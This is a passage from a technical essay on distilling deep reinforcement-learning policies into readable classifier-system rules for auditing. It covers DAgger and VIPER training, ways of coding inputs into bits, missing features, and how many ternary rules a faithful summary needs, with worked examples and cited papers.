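If there are few enough states, the auditor can use all of them. Garrido-Merchán's program begins with the possible starting states, adds every state that any action could lead to, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. His key-and-door puzzle has 16,944 reachable states. The method needs a complete model of the environment but no held-out states, since the auditor can count every disagreement. The auditor still has to choose how much weight each state gets in training. Garrido-Merchán weights states by how often the teacher visits them. In a classifier system, the auditor could do this by presenting common states more often, which would also give the rules for those states more chances to reproduce.

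When there are too many states to list, the obvious source of training examples is a record of the teacher's own runs. But mistakes can compound once the rules take control. Suppose the rules disagree with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits. In a run of T steps, they have about T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε. That mistake can lead to states the teacher never visits, where the rules had no training and may be wrong for all the remaining steps. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε, which is ten per run when ε is 0.001 and T is 100.

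Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record the states and the teacher's actions, and train a surrogate on them.
2. Run the surrogate, and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

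The surrogate drives the robot, but the teacher always supplies the labels. If the surrogate drives into a corner, the next training set includes the actions the teacher would take to get out. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the total penalty for one of the surrogates will exceed the teacher's by at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the training error on all the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the teacher takes over afterwards. If the teacher can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the extra penalty grows at most in proportion to T. But if one mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

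DAgger's proof requires a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed surrogate in hindsight. Neither decision trees nor evolutionary search over rules has this guarantee, so an LCS could be trained with DAgger's procedure, but the proof wouldn't apply.

DAgger is less clearly needed when the rules only explain the network. If the network stays in control, the robot visits the states the network leads it to, and the rules' errors can't compound because the rules never act. The network's own runs are then the natural training data, and adding states from the rules' runs may even do harm by taking up room in a limited rule population. But machines get pushed off course, and an auditor may want to know what the network would do in states it rarely reaches. Runs controlled by the rules are an easy way to find such states, and they also test the rules' wildcards where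 the original data can't. A sensible compromise is to train on both kinds of state and report fidelity separately for each.

DAgger also requires a teacher it can query on new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) calls this the main drawback of such methods. Its alternative fits a simple policy, such as a linear one, to a fixed set of recorded runs. The simple policy is trained to match the teacher's action probabilities, with more weight on actions that are much better than the alternatives by the teacher's estimates. An auditor with only logs would have to work this way.

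### Weighting costly mistakes

Some disagreements between the surrogate and the teacher matter much more than others. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example. An agent stands in a corridor with one prize just off it near the left end and a very slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left until it is one square from the end, then steps down to the prize. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in only one of the states it visits, but it misses the prize and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly as much as the teacher.

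To account for such differences, they use the teacher's action values. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the teacher's policy, and let V(s) be the expected return from following the teacher's policy from state s onward. A surrogate that takes action a in state s loses V(s) − Q(s, a). On average, the sum of these losses over a run of the surrogate equals the return it loses relative to the teacher.

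VIPER, their algorithm, uses a simpler quantity that doesn't depend on the surrogate's action:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The weight w(s) is how much value the robot loses by taking the worst action in state s instead of the best. VIPER collects states as DAgger does. Before each round of training, it draws a new sample from the collected data, choosing states with probability proportional to w(s), and trains an ordinary decision tree on that sample. When the robot's charger is straight ahead, driving forward is worth 10 and turning away is worth 6.2, since turning back takes another step. The weight is therefore 10 − 6.2 = 3.8. The reading in the table has a weight of 3.1 − 1.8 = 1.3, so it would appear in the sample about a third as often if the two readings were equally common in the collected data.

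VIPER produced much smaller trees than plain DAgger in their main experiment, in which the teacher played the video game Pong perfectly and the trees received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. A perfect score took 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger, and a score of 20 out of 21 took 127 and 3,459. These figures don't show how often the trees agreed with the teacher. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that VIPER's trees don't give the best available trade-off between size and performance, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) pointed out that the copied policy performs poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well.

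The resampling would work in an LCS with no change to the rules. If the rule 10##1# → turn left agrees with the teacher in seven of its eight readings, and all eight have equal weight, its UCS fitness is (7/8)¹⁰, or about 0.26. If the eighth reading has ten times the weight of the others, the rule is right in only 7 of every 17 presentations and its fitness falls to about 0.0001, so a narrower rule will replace it. If the eighth reading has a tenth of the weight, fitness rises to about 0.87 and the broad rule survives. The population would therefore have narrower rules where mistakes matter most and broad rules with some errors elsewhere.

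Multiplying XCS's payoffs by the weights would be a mistake, because a rule that matched the teacher in every state would then receive different payoffs in different states, and XCS would treat it as inaccurate.

One weakness of the weights for an audit is that they come from the teacher's own estimates. If the network underestimates the danger of a situation, that situation will get a low weight, and the rules will be least reliable where the auditor most needs them. The weights also ignore near-ties between actions. In the table's example, turning right is only 0.1 worse than the best action, but the state gets a weight of 1.3 because driving into the wall is 1.3 worse. If the teacher has no action values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithms of its action probabilities instead. The weight then depends on the ratio of the highest probability to the lowest, which measures the network's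 confidence more than how much a wrong action would matter.

XCS could avoid the problem with near-ties by learning how much value each action loses, with Q(s, a) − V(s) as the payoff. The teacher's preferred action would always have a payoff of 0, provided it is also the highest-valued action, so a broad rule for it could stay accurate across readings with different values. Turning right would have a payoff of −0.1 and driving into the wall −1.3. Rules for the other actions would still split wherever their payoffs vary. This combination is a suggestion, and there seems to be no published test of it.

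### The whole procedure

A version with UCS labels, DAgger and optional weighting might look like this:

```
freeze the teacher and fix an order for breaking ties
set aside some complete teacher runs for validation, others for testing
D = states from the remaining teacher runs

for round = 1 to N:
    for each new state s in D:
        label(s)  = the teacher's most probable action
        weight(s) = V(s) - min over a of Q(s, a)    # or 1, for no weighting
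    population = empty
    repeat K times:
        draw s from D with probability proportional to weight(s)
        update UCS with the input encode(s) and the answer label(s)
    save the population
    run the saved rules; where no rule matches, let the teacher act
    add the states reached to D

keep the population with the highest fidelity on the validation runs
measure its fidelity and coverage once, on the test runs
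```

The function encode turns the network's inputs into the bits that ternary conditions need. For an XCS with fixed payoffs, the update line would become a loop over the actions, giving the labelled action a payoff of 1000 and the rest 0. For scale, VIPER's Pong experiment used 80 rounds of ten sampled runs each.

The auditor should set aside complete runs for testing because neighbouring states in a run are often nearly identical, and a random split would put near-copies of the training states in the test set. Even with separate runs, the same bit string may appear in both sets, so the auditor should also report fidelity on strings that never appeared in training. This is the only direct test of whether the wildcards generalise correctly.

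Published methods already freeze the teacher, copy its most probable action, have it label the states the surrogate visits, and resample those states by the loss a wrong action would cause. Their surrogates are trees or logical clauses. The proposal adds three things: using UCS, an established method for labelled data, as the surrogate in this loop; letting the teacher act where no rule matches; and choosing among the rounds by fidelity when the rules are for auditing rather than control. The nearest classifier system that Schönberner and colleagues report in imitation learning is ROIL, by Tianrungroj and Iba, but its rules are in natural language and a large language model does the matching.

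Each round would start with an empty population, just as VIPER trains a new tree every time. Keeping the old population would save computation, but a UCS rule's accuracy is computed over all its past trials, so after the data change, an old rule could keep a high score from an easier set of states.

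## What can the conditions refer to?

In the training procedure, a function called encode turned the network's inputs into bits. A ternary condition can only refer to those bits, so whoever writes encode decides what the rules can be about. Encode was easy to write for the six-sensor robot, since each sensor already gives a 0 or a 1 with a plain meaning. But most deep policies take in numbers, images or text, and some also remember earlier inputs.

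### Turning a number into bits

Suppose the robot also measures its motor's temperature in whole degrees, from 0 to 79 °C. The designer divides the scale into eight bands of ten degrees. Four codings are common:

- Plain binary numbers the bands from 0 to 7 and writes the number in three bits, from 000 to 111.
- Gray code also uses three bits, but neighbouring bands always differ in exactly one of them: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100.
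- One-hot coding has one bit for each band, and only the current band's bit is 1.
- Thermometer coding has one bit for each threshold: "at least 10", "at least 20" and so on up to "at least 70".

With the motor at 34 °C, they give:

| Coding | 34 °C | "30 to 49" as one condition | A condition that joins separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary | 011 | impossible | #11 (30–39 or 70–79) |
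| Gray | 010 | #10 | 0#0 (0–9 or 30–39) |
| One-hot | 00010000 | 000##000 | 000#000# (30–39 or 70–79) |
| Thermometer | 1110000 | ##1#0## | none |

In plain binary, replacing the last bit of 011 with a wildcard gives 01#, which matches a sensible range, 20 to 39. Replacing the first bit gives #11, which matches both 30 to 39 (011) and 70 to 79 (111). The range from 30 to 49 needs two rules because its codes, 011 and 100, differ in every bit, and the only condition that matches both is ###, which matches every value.

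Joined ranges can be dangerous. Suppose the motor never went above 60 °C in the training data and the network drives forward at 34 °C. The rule #11 → drive forward could then be right in every training state it matched, so the extra range would not lower its accuracy. If the motor later overheats to 75 °C, the rule still recommends driving forward, based on evidence from a motor at 34 °C.

*Efficient Use of heuristics for accelerating XCS-based Policy Learning in Markov Games* describes an XCS that learned a simplified game of soccer from rewards. The researchers numbered the cells of the pitch and wrote each player's cell in six bits. Under one rule, the player in cell 22 moves right if the opponent's bits match 0#11##, which means the opponent is in cells 12 to 15 or 28 to 31. In a second game, they coded rows and columns separately. One condition in that game began with 0##00# and had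 only wildcards after that, so it covers rows 0 to 3 and columns 0 and 1, a single block that a reader can picture. The researchers acknowledge that cell numbers weren't the best choice for interpretation, and say they used them to allow a comparison with other methods.

Gray code reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Of the 27 possible three-character conditions, 12 join separate ranges in plain binary and eight do in Gray code. One-hot coding can express any set of bands, because a 0 excludes a band and a wildcard allows it. But it makes scattered sets as easy to write as continuous ones, so it is best suited to categories with no order, such as carpet, tile and ramp.

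In thermometer coding, every condition that can match anything covers one continuous range. The highest threshold with a 1 sets the bottom of the range and the lowest threshold with a 0 sets the top, so ##1#0## means "at least 30 and below 50". The same range can be written in several ways, such as 111#0##, so a program should reduce each condition to its two limits before anyone reads it. The main drawback is length, since a resolution of one degree takes 79 bits, compared with seven in plain binary. For an audit, thermometer coding still seems the best default for ordered quantities.

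Rules cannot distinguish between temperatures in the same band, however the bands are coded. If the network waits at 37 °C and above but drives on below that, the rules will be wrong for at least three of the ten temperatures in the band from 30 to 39. Finer bands reduce the error but need more bits and usually more rules. The auditor could instead run the network at every temperature, with its other inputs fixed, and put a threshold where the action changes. This works well only if the action changes at roughly the same temperature when the other inputs vary.

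Coarse bands are sometimes enough for control. Schönberner and colleagues report that Orhand and Ayadi got a related kind of classifier system to balance a pole on a moving cart by dividing the continuous measurements into bands and correcting a bias in how the system learned. The system learned from rewards, so the result doesn't show that bands can capture another policy's choices.

### Intervals instead of bits

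The usual alternative is to use real values instead of bits. XCSR, the version of XCS for real-valued inputs, typically gives each input a lower and an upper bound, as in "temperature between 31.7 and 48.2". The evolutionary search adjusts the bounds, so nobody has to choose bands in advance. With only one pair of bounds per input, a condition can't match two separate ranges without also matching the values between them.

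Interval rules are harder to read than they look. A rule about ten inputs contains 20 numbers. A wildcard in a ternary rule shows immediately that an input doesn't matter, but "between 0.4 and 78.9" on a scale from 0 to 79 looks like a restriction even though it excludes almost nothing. Decimal bounds also suggest more precision than the data may support. If the training data contain no temperatures between 45 and 52, a bound of 48.2 is an arbitrary point in that gap.

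Intervals also handle relationships between inputs badly. Suppose the robot measures the free space on its left and right, each from 0 to 10 metres, and the network turns towards the side with more room. On a graph of the two distances, the border between left and right turns is a diagonal line, but a rule with one interval for each distance covers a rectangle. Seven rules covering one large square, two smaller ones and four smaller still would leave an eighth of the left-turn area uncovered. With a single bit for "more room on the left", one short rule would cover the whole area.

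*Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* compares ten kinds of condition on 25 classification datasets. Rectangles had the worst average rank for accuracy on unseen data, partly because they learned slowly. On one artificial classification problem with 20 inputs, their accuracy was 55% after 50 passes through the data and 97% after 300. Fuzzy conditions did best. An input can match them to a degree between 0 and 1, so 34 °C might count as 0.6 "warm". Words like "warm" are easy to read, but partial matches mean an auditor can no longer simply say whether a rule applies. The winning system reduces this problem by changing fuzzy conditions into plain intervals in rules that are already accurate. None of the tests involved copying a policy.

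XCSF, a version of XCS for approximating functions, often replaces a rule's fixed prediction with a linear formula. This would suit an auditor who fits the rules to the teacher's action values, since one rule could cover states with different values. But the point where the choice changes may then not appear in any condition. Suppose one rule predicts 2 + 0.1t for turning left at temperature t, another predicts 5 − 0.02t for waiting, and both apply from 0 to 79 °C. The robot waits below 25 °C and turns left above it, but a reader can find the 25 only by working out where the two formulas are equal.

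Some researchers have made each condition a small neural network. Schönberner and colleagues report that such conditions can work better than intervals in tasks with several steps. But an auditor would then have to interpret many smaller unreadable networks instead of one.

### From pixels to named features

For a reader to understand the rules, something has to translate the image into named features, such as walls or chargers. Conditions could refer to individual pixels, but a reader couldn't connect a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,117 to a wall or a charger.

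In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) built such a translation for 13 Atari games. Their program treats the most common colour in a frame as background and groups touching pixels of the same colour into objects, or sprites. It records each sprite's position and works out its velocity from the previous frame. They trained a decision tree on these features to predict the actions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning agent that plays from pixels.

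The tree learned from 25 runs in which the agent did nothing for the first 0 to 24 steps, and it was tested on five more in which the agent did nothing for the first 25 to 29. In the 11 games whose graphics suited the program, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 90% to 99.9% of the test frames. The test runs were probably easy to predict, since they differed from the training runs only in how long the agent waited at the start. When the game also repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, which makes runs more varied, the tree matched the agent in 65% to 98.5% of frames.

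The other two games did not fit the program's assumptions about sprites. In Boxing, a moving hand keeps producing new shapes, and the tree matched the agent in only 58% of the test frames without random repeats. Sieusahai and Guzdial suspect that the features also lacked the relative positions of objects, which the agent was using.

The surrogate tree can also agree closely with the agent by using features that merely accompany the ones the agent uses. To check for this, the researchers altered the sprites that mattered most to the tree and gave the altered states to the agent. The agent changed its action 72% of the time on average. This is some evidence that the tree and the agent depend on the same objects, but the paper doesn't report, for comparison, how often the agent changed its action after equally large alterations to other sprites.

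Even in games that suit it, the translation makes mistakes. The ball and paddle in Breakout are the same colour, so when they touch, the program merges them into a third kind of sprite. Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that the way they group pixels loses no information about the frame, but that doesn't guarantee that a sprite labelled "ball" is always the ball.

Reading the rules can't reveal errors in the translation from images to bits. Suppose a camera program sets the robot's "charger in view" bit and mistakes a vending machine for a charger. The rule "if a charger is in view and the battery is low, drive forward" may describe the network perfectly whenever the bit is right. When the robot faces the vending machine with a low battery, the rule's action is still to drive forward, but the network, which takes the image itself as input, may turn the robot away. A fidelity test that includes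 this scene would then count a disagreement, but the rule's text wouldn't show the cause. Similarly, checking that no rule drives forward when the "wall ahead" bit is 1 covers only walls the camera program detects. The auditor therefore has to test the translation separately, by comparing its bits with what people see in a sample of images.

Automatic compression doesn't avoid the problem. Schönberner and colleagues describe a system that first trains a network to compress greyscale images into short lists of numbers, then passes those numbers to XCSF. The lists were shorter than the shrunken images used for comparison, but a reader can't interpret a rule that requires the seventh number to lie between −0.3 and 0.8 without knowing what that number represents.

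### Conditions in words

Ordinary language may seem a natural choice for the conditions of a policy that acts on text. ROIL, the system in which a language model does the matching, uses it for interactive text tasks. As Schönberner and colleagues describe it, the model also improves the rules by revising prompts so that the system imitates demonstrated behaviour. The basic version has no evolutionary search, and adding one that used only mutation brought no improvement. ROIL did better than ReAct, a well-known method for getting language models to act in such tasks, but the survey doesn't report how often ROIL's choices agreed with the demonstrations.

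Matching in ROIL is less explicit than ternary matching. Everyone who checks whether 100010 matches 10##1# will get the same answer. Whether a situation matches "if the container is nearly full and nobody needs it, empty it" depends on what counts as nearly full and on who might need the container. The language model's answer may differ from a reader's, and may change after an update. The rules therefore describe a policy only in combination with a particular model, and a neural network again makes part of the decision.

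As a compromise, the language model could be used only to answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each situation, such as "is the container more than 90% full?" Each answer would set one bit, and ternary rules would use the bits to choose an action. The model can still answer wrongly, but the auditor can save its answers and compare a sample with people's. *RIMRULE* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language models that use software tools, which stores each rule in both natural language and a structured symbolic form. If a surrogate did the same, the auditor could check the symbolic version mechanically, but would also have to check that the two versions mean the same thing.

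### When the bits leave something out

Even when the bits are correct, there may be too few of them to determine what the network does. Suppose the network that controls the six-sensor robot has a memory, and the current reading is 000010, which means no walls nearby, no charger in view, low battery and no load. The network turns left if the robot passed a charger on its left a moment ago, and drives forward otherwise.

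| Current reading | One step earlier | Teacher's action |
|---|---|---|
| 000010 | passed a charger on the left | turn left |
| 000010 | saw no charger | drive forward |

The same rules match both cases, with the same stored statistics, so the vote is the same. Any fixed policy over these six bits must be wrong in one of the two cases, however many rules it has and however long it trains. The same limit applies to a decision tree or a complete table of the 64 readings.

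The limit is easy to calculate. For each bit string b, the best that any surrogate can do is choose the action that the teacher takes most often there:

highest possible fidelity = Σ P(b) × maxₐ P(a | b), summing over all bit strings b

Here P(b) is the share of states with bit string b, and P(a | b) is the share of those states in which the teacher takes action a. Suppose 20% of the robot's states have bit string 000010, and the teacher turns left in 30% of those and drives forward in the rest. The rules then disagree with the teacher in at least 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of all states, so their fidelity can't exceed 94%.

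An auditor can estimate this ceiling from recorded runs before training any rules, by grouping the states by bit string and counting the actions in each group. The estimate will be too high if many strings appear only once, because a single record can't show conflicting actions. After training, the auditor can also look for fully specified rules with low accuracy. In UCS, the rule 000010 → drive forward would have an accuracy of 0.7 and a fitness of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. The rule has no wildcards, so overgenerality can't be the cause. If the teacher always takes its most probable action and breaks ties consistently, its inputs or memory must contain information that the bits don't.

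Some missing features are part of the current state and don't involve memory. In the soccer game, the 12 bits gave the two players' positions but not who had the ball. A player with the ball and a player chasing it could therefore have identical bits, though they would often need to move in different directions. The researchers suggest adding possession of the ball to the state.

When the game could repeat the previous action, Sieusahai and Guzdial dealt with a similar gap by giving the tree that action as an extra feature, because the agent's frames already contained implicit information about it. For the robot, a bit for "charger on the left one step ago" would separate the two cases in the table. This fix is harder if the teacher is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from step to step as its memory. The auditor can copy those numbers but has to work out what they represent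 before a rule can refer to them in words.

Classifier systems that learn from rewards have trouble with hidden information too. Schönberner and colleagues describe a study in which Łabędzki and Unold tested several related systems in 26 mazes where different places can look the same. Even the variant designed to tell such places apart couldn't fully do so in the complex mazes, and Łabędzki and Unold suggest adding a memory. Someone copying a network can find the missing feature more easily, because two recorded states with the same bits but different actions show where to look for it.

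## How many rules does a faithful summary need?

If the bits determine what the network does, ternary rules can reproduce its choices exactly, because one fully specified rule for each bit string always works, but those rules only restate the full table. Rules help an auditor only if wildcards make the list much shorter. How much shorter they can make it is largely a mathematical question, and the results for bit strings apply directly to ternary rules. Nobody seems to have counted how many ternary rules a trained deep policy needs.

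### Counting conditions

Each position in a condition can be 0, 1 or the wildcard #, so n bits allow 3ⁿ conditions. The robot's six sensors allow 729 conditions, or 2,916 rules with its four actions. Forty sensors allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ conditions. A condition with k fixed bits has n − k wildcards and matches 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs.

Even with so many conditions to choose from, most policies have no short description. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions based on 40 bits. There are 2 to the power 2⁴⁰ such policies. Writing down one rule takes about 64 bits (40 × log₂3 for the condition and one for the action), so lists of r rules can describe at most about 2⁶⁴ʳ policies. More than half of all policies therefore need at least 2⁴⁰/64 rules, or about 17 billion. Giving each rule another 64 bits of statistics to use in a vote only halves that number.

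Unlike most of these policies, a trained network presumably follows some pattern, and the length of the rule list depends on what kind.

### Rules that can't be made wider

Engineers who wanted to build circuits from as few parts as possible worked on the same problem, and two of their terms are useful here. An implicant of an action is a condition under which the network always takes that action. It is a prime implicant if changing any of its fixed bits to a wildcard would make it match a state where the network does something else. Suppose the robot's network turns left exactly when there is a wall ahead and no wall to the left. The rule 10##1# → turn left is accurate, but its condition isn't prime, because 10#### → turn left is accurate too. The condition 10#### is prime, because 1##### and #0#### both match states where the network does something else.

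*On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014) defines a prime implicant geometrically. The inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each condition picks out a smaller cube inside it. A prime implicant is a smaller cube that can't grow without including a corner where the function is false.

The logician W. V. Quine proved that the smallest formula of this kind consists entirely of prime implicants, provided that every extra fixed bit adds to the formula's size. *A Canonical Partition of the Primes of Logic Functions* (2013) recounts the result. It holds because one can widen any rule that isn't prime until it is, and the rule will still cover everything it covered before. An auditor looking for the shortest list of accurate rules can therefore ignore rules that aren't prime.

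XCS searches for the same rules. *XCS Cannot Learn All Boolean Functions* (Ioannides, Barrett and Eder, 2011) describes it as a logic optimiser when the task has two possible actions and the payoffs are 1000 and 0. Each of its best rules is in effect a prime implicant, and it searches for the prime implicants of both actions at once. With more than two actions, each action has its own prime implicants.

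### Eight rules or eighteen

The number of prime implicants can be much larger than the number of rules a summary needs. The six-bit multiplexer, whose two address bits select which of four data bits is the answer, is a good example. For a rule to be accurate when its answer is 1, every data bit that its address part might select has to be 1:

| Address part | Data bits that must be 1 | Prime implicants for the answer 1 |
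|---|---|---|
| both bits fixed | one | 001###, 01#1##, 10##1#, 11###1 |
| one bit fixed | two | 0#11##, 1###11, #01#1#, #1#1#1 |
| both wildcards | four | ##1111 |

The answer 1 has one prime implicant for each of the 3² = 9 ways to write a two-character address. The answer 0 has nine more, with 0s in place of the 1s in the data bits, so the total is 18.

The four conditions in the first row and their four counterparts for the answer 0 cover every input, and no smaller accurate set can. Take the input 001000, where the selected data bit is 1 and the other three are 0. Of the nine prime implicants for the answer 1, only 001### matches it, since the others require a different address or a second data bit equal to 1. Any accurate rule for this input must therefore be 001### → 1 or something narrower. Each combination of address and answer has one such input, which makes eight, and no accurate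 rule can cover two of them.

The other ten prime implicants are accurate but redundant. For example, every input that matches 0#11## also matches either 001### or 01#1##. Liu (2021), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Understanding Patterns in Data*, nevertheless prefers to collect every accurate rule that no broader accurate rule covers, and calls the result the "natural solution".

With k address bits, the same reasoning gives 2 × 2ᵏ necessary rules and 2 × 3ᵏ prime implicants. The 70-bit multiplexer has six address bits, so it needs 128 rules and has 1,458 prime implicants. Its full table would have about 10²¹ rows.

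### Parity and majority

Wildcards are useless for parity, where the answer is 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a rule with any wildcards is wrong for half of the inputs it matches. An accurate rule set for n-bit inputs needs all 2ⁿ fully specified rules.

The majority function is less extreme. On 11 bits, the answer is 1 if at least six bits are 1. A prime implicant for the answer 1 fixes exactly six bits as 1s and has wildcards in the other five. There are 462 ways to choose six positions out of 11, so the answer 1 has 462 prime implicants, and the answer 0 has another 462. *A Comparison of Learning Classifier Systems' Rule Compaction Algorithms for Knowledge Visualization* (Liu, Browne and Xue, 2021) gives the same total of 924 rules for the optimal solution. None is redundant, because an input with exactly six 1s matches only one of the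 rules for the answer 1, and the same is true of 0s. Wildcards shorten the table only from 2,048 rows to 924. On 21 bits, each answer needs 352,716 rules.

Yet anyone can describe parity or majority in one sentence. The long lists come from the ternary notation, which can fix or ignore individual bits but can't count them. If the designer added a bit for "more 1s than 0s", two rules would be enough for majority. *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* describes a system that learns reusable pieces of logic from simpler problems and builds its rules from them. The system captures the general logic of multiplexers, majority and parity, so it can solve them at any length, but a reader has to understand the pieces to understand the rules.

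Voting can also shorten the list. Suppose there are 11 rules of the form "if this bit is 1, answer 1" and 11 of the form "if this bit is 0, answer 0". If all 22 have equal weight and the answer with the larger total wins, the system computes the majority perfectly. But each rule alone is right only 62% of the time, so no single rule reliably describes what the system does. A classifier system that rewards accuracy would also tend to replace these rules with narrower ones.

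### The worst case

Chandra and Markowsky (1978), in *On the Number of Prime Implicants*, studied how many prime implicants a function of n bits can have. *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* puts the maximum between order 3ⁿ/n and order 3ⁿ/√n. According to Chukhrov's *Properties of Boolean functions with the extremal number of prime implicants*, a symmetric "belt" function reaches the lower bound for large n.

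A six-bit belt function outputs 1 when two, three or four of its bits are 1. Each prime implicant for that output fixes two bits as 1s and two as 0s, which gives 90 prime implicants, but only 50 inputs produce a 1. An accurate list never needs more than one rule per input. The bounds of Chandra and Markowsky apply to the complete collection of prime implicants, so they can greatly exceed the length of the shortest accurate list.

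A short list does limit the size of the complete collection. If k accurate rules are enough to cover an action, that action has at most 2ᵏ − 1 prime implicants. For the answer 1 in the six-bit multiplexer, k is 4, so the limit is 15. The actual number is nine. Mossé, Sha and Tan, in *A Generalization of the Satisfiability Coding Lemma and Its Applications*, prove a limit for networks that take an action unless at least one of a list of short conditions holds. If each condition fixes at most w bits, the number of prime implicants is at most about n × 3^(n(1 − c/w)), where c is a positive constant. This is smaller than the general bound but still exponential in n.

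Finding the shortest list is also hard. *Minimizing DNF Formulas* treats it as a set-cover problem, in which one picks as few sets as possible to cover every item. The greedy method repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most uncovered inputs. Its list can be longer than the shortest by a factor of order log N, where N = 2ⁿ is the number of rows in the table, so the factor grows in proportion to n. The method also needs the whole table from the start. A large population after training is therefore weak evidence that the network needs many rules, since training may have missed a shorter set.

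### A short list can still be hard to learn

Ioannides and colleagues found that XCS can have more trouble with five conditions than with eight. They compared the six-bit multiplexer, which needs eight, with another six-bit function that needs only five. The second function's shortest list of prime implicants has two conditions for the answer 1, 0#10## and 01#0##, and three for the answer 0. They started XCS with the ideal rules for each function, including those for wrong answers, and let the genetic algorithm continue. On the multiplexer, XCS kept all the ideal rules and reached 100% accuracy. On the other function, only about 60% of the ideal rules remained after 10,000 trials, and accuracy never settled at 100%.

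Ioannides and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap. No two of the multiplexer's eight conditions match the same input, but 0#10## and 01#0## both match any input that begins with 0110. Because rules in an action set share fitness, two accurate rules that often appear together each get less of it, so they have fewer offspring and XCS is more likely to delete them. Replacing 01#0## with the narrower 0100## would remove the overlap, but XCS's bias toward general rules makes this less likely.

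The same thing happened on a real problem from chip testing with only seven bits. The ideal set had 60 rules, and after two million trials XCS had 33 of them, 20 of which it had lost and recently rediscovered. Ioannides and colleagues say that the great majority of Boolean functions have overlaps of this kind. UCS, in the form described earlier, might do better because its rules don't share fitness. Liu's remedy for XCS-style systems detects overgeneral rules and corrects them directly. It improved accuracy on overlapping problems but made training take more computation.

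### Slanted boundaries

When the network's inputs are continuous, the number of rules also depends on the shape of the boundaries between actions. Suppose a policy has d inputs, each divided into B bands that contain equal shares of the visited states. The bands form a grid of Bᵈ cells. Rules built from these thresholds, such as ternary conditions with thermometer coding, treat all the states in a cell alike, so the surrogate can assign only one action to each cell.

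Garrido-Merchán proves that the lowest possible disagreement rate falls at least as fast as 1/B:

lowest disagreement ≤ C × ρ × P / B

Here P is the area of the boundary between actions (its length, if there are two inputs), and ρ is the highest density of visited states. The constant C depends on the number of inputs and how the visited states are spread. The theorem assumes, among other things, that P and ρ are finite.

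To prove it, he gives each cell the action that the network takes in most of the cell's visited states. Cells that lie entirely on one side of the boundary then have no errors. The other cells touch the boundary. Their width shrinks like 1/B, so they fit inside a layer around the boundary whose thickness does too. The layer's volume is roughly the boundary's area times the layer's thickness, and multiplying that volume by the highest density of states gives the bound.

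His next result shows that finer bands can't do better than this when a flat boundary is slanted, meaning it depends on at least two inputs. A slanted boundary passes close to the centre of a number of cells proportional to Bᵈ⁻¹, leaving at least a fixed fraction of each cell on either side. Whichever action the surrogate chooses for such a cell, it is wrong on at least that fraction. He assumes that states are spread evenly, so each cell contains 1/Bᵈ of them and the total error is at least a constant times Bᵈ⁻¹/Bᵈ, or 1/B. In numerical tests with two, three and four inputs, the disagreement rate and the number of boundary cells both changed with B at close to the predicted rates.

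According to the abstract of Garrido-Merchán's paper, a slanted boundary requires at least on the order of Bᵈ⁻¹ rules, where d is the number of inputs and B is the number of bands each input is divided into. But the proof counts the cells that the boundary crosses, and one rule can cover many cells. Suppose a network with six inputs turns left whenever the first input is larger than the second, and ignores the other four. With ten bands per input, its boundary crosses 100,000 cells. Yet ten rules of the form "the first input is in band i or higher, and the second is in band i or lower" cover the left turns, with wildcards for the other four inputs.

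The claim about rules does hold for a flat boundary that depends on every input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the network turns left if their sum is above a threshold just under half its maximum. Some cells on the left-turn side would switch sides if any one input dropped by one band. A rule that covered two of these cells would also cover the cell with the lower of their two bands for each input. That cell is on the other side, so the rule would be wrong there. Each of these cells therefore needs its own rule, and the same argument works for the other action.

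With six inputs and ten bands, one can label each cell with six digits from 0 to 9. The left-turn side consists of the cells whose digits add up to at least 27, and the cells that need their own rules are those whose digits add up to exactly 27. There are 55,252 of these. The other action needs 54,747 rules, one for each cell whose digits add up to 26. The totals for different grids are:

| Bands per input | Rules, 2 inputs | Disagreement, 2 inputs | Rules, 6 inputs | Disagreement, 6 inputs |
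|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 35 | 19% |
| 5 | 9 | 10% | 3,437 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 19 | 5% | 109,999 | 3.7% |

These are the smallest rule sets that choose the better action in every cell. Going from five bands to ten halves the disagreement in both cases, but it takes about twice as many rules with two inputs and 32 times as many with six.

A rule language that could compare sums would need only two rules, one for each side. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use such conditions, which require a weighted sum of the inputs to fall below a limit. These conditions can also follow a curved boundary with far fewer splits than thresholds on single inputs would need. But a reader has to work out what a sum of, say, speed, angle and distance means, which is harder than reading a range for each.

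### Universal approximation

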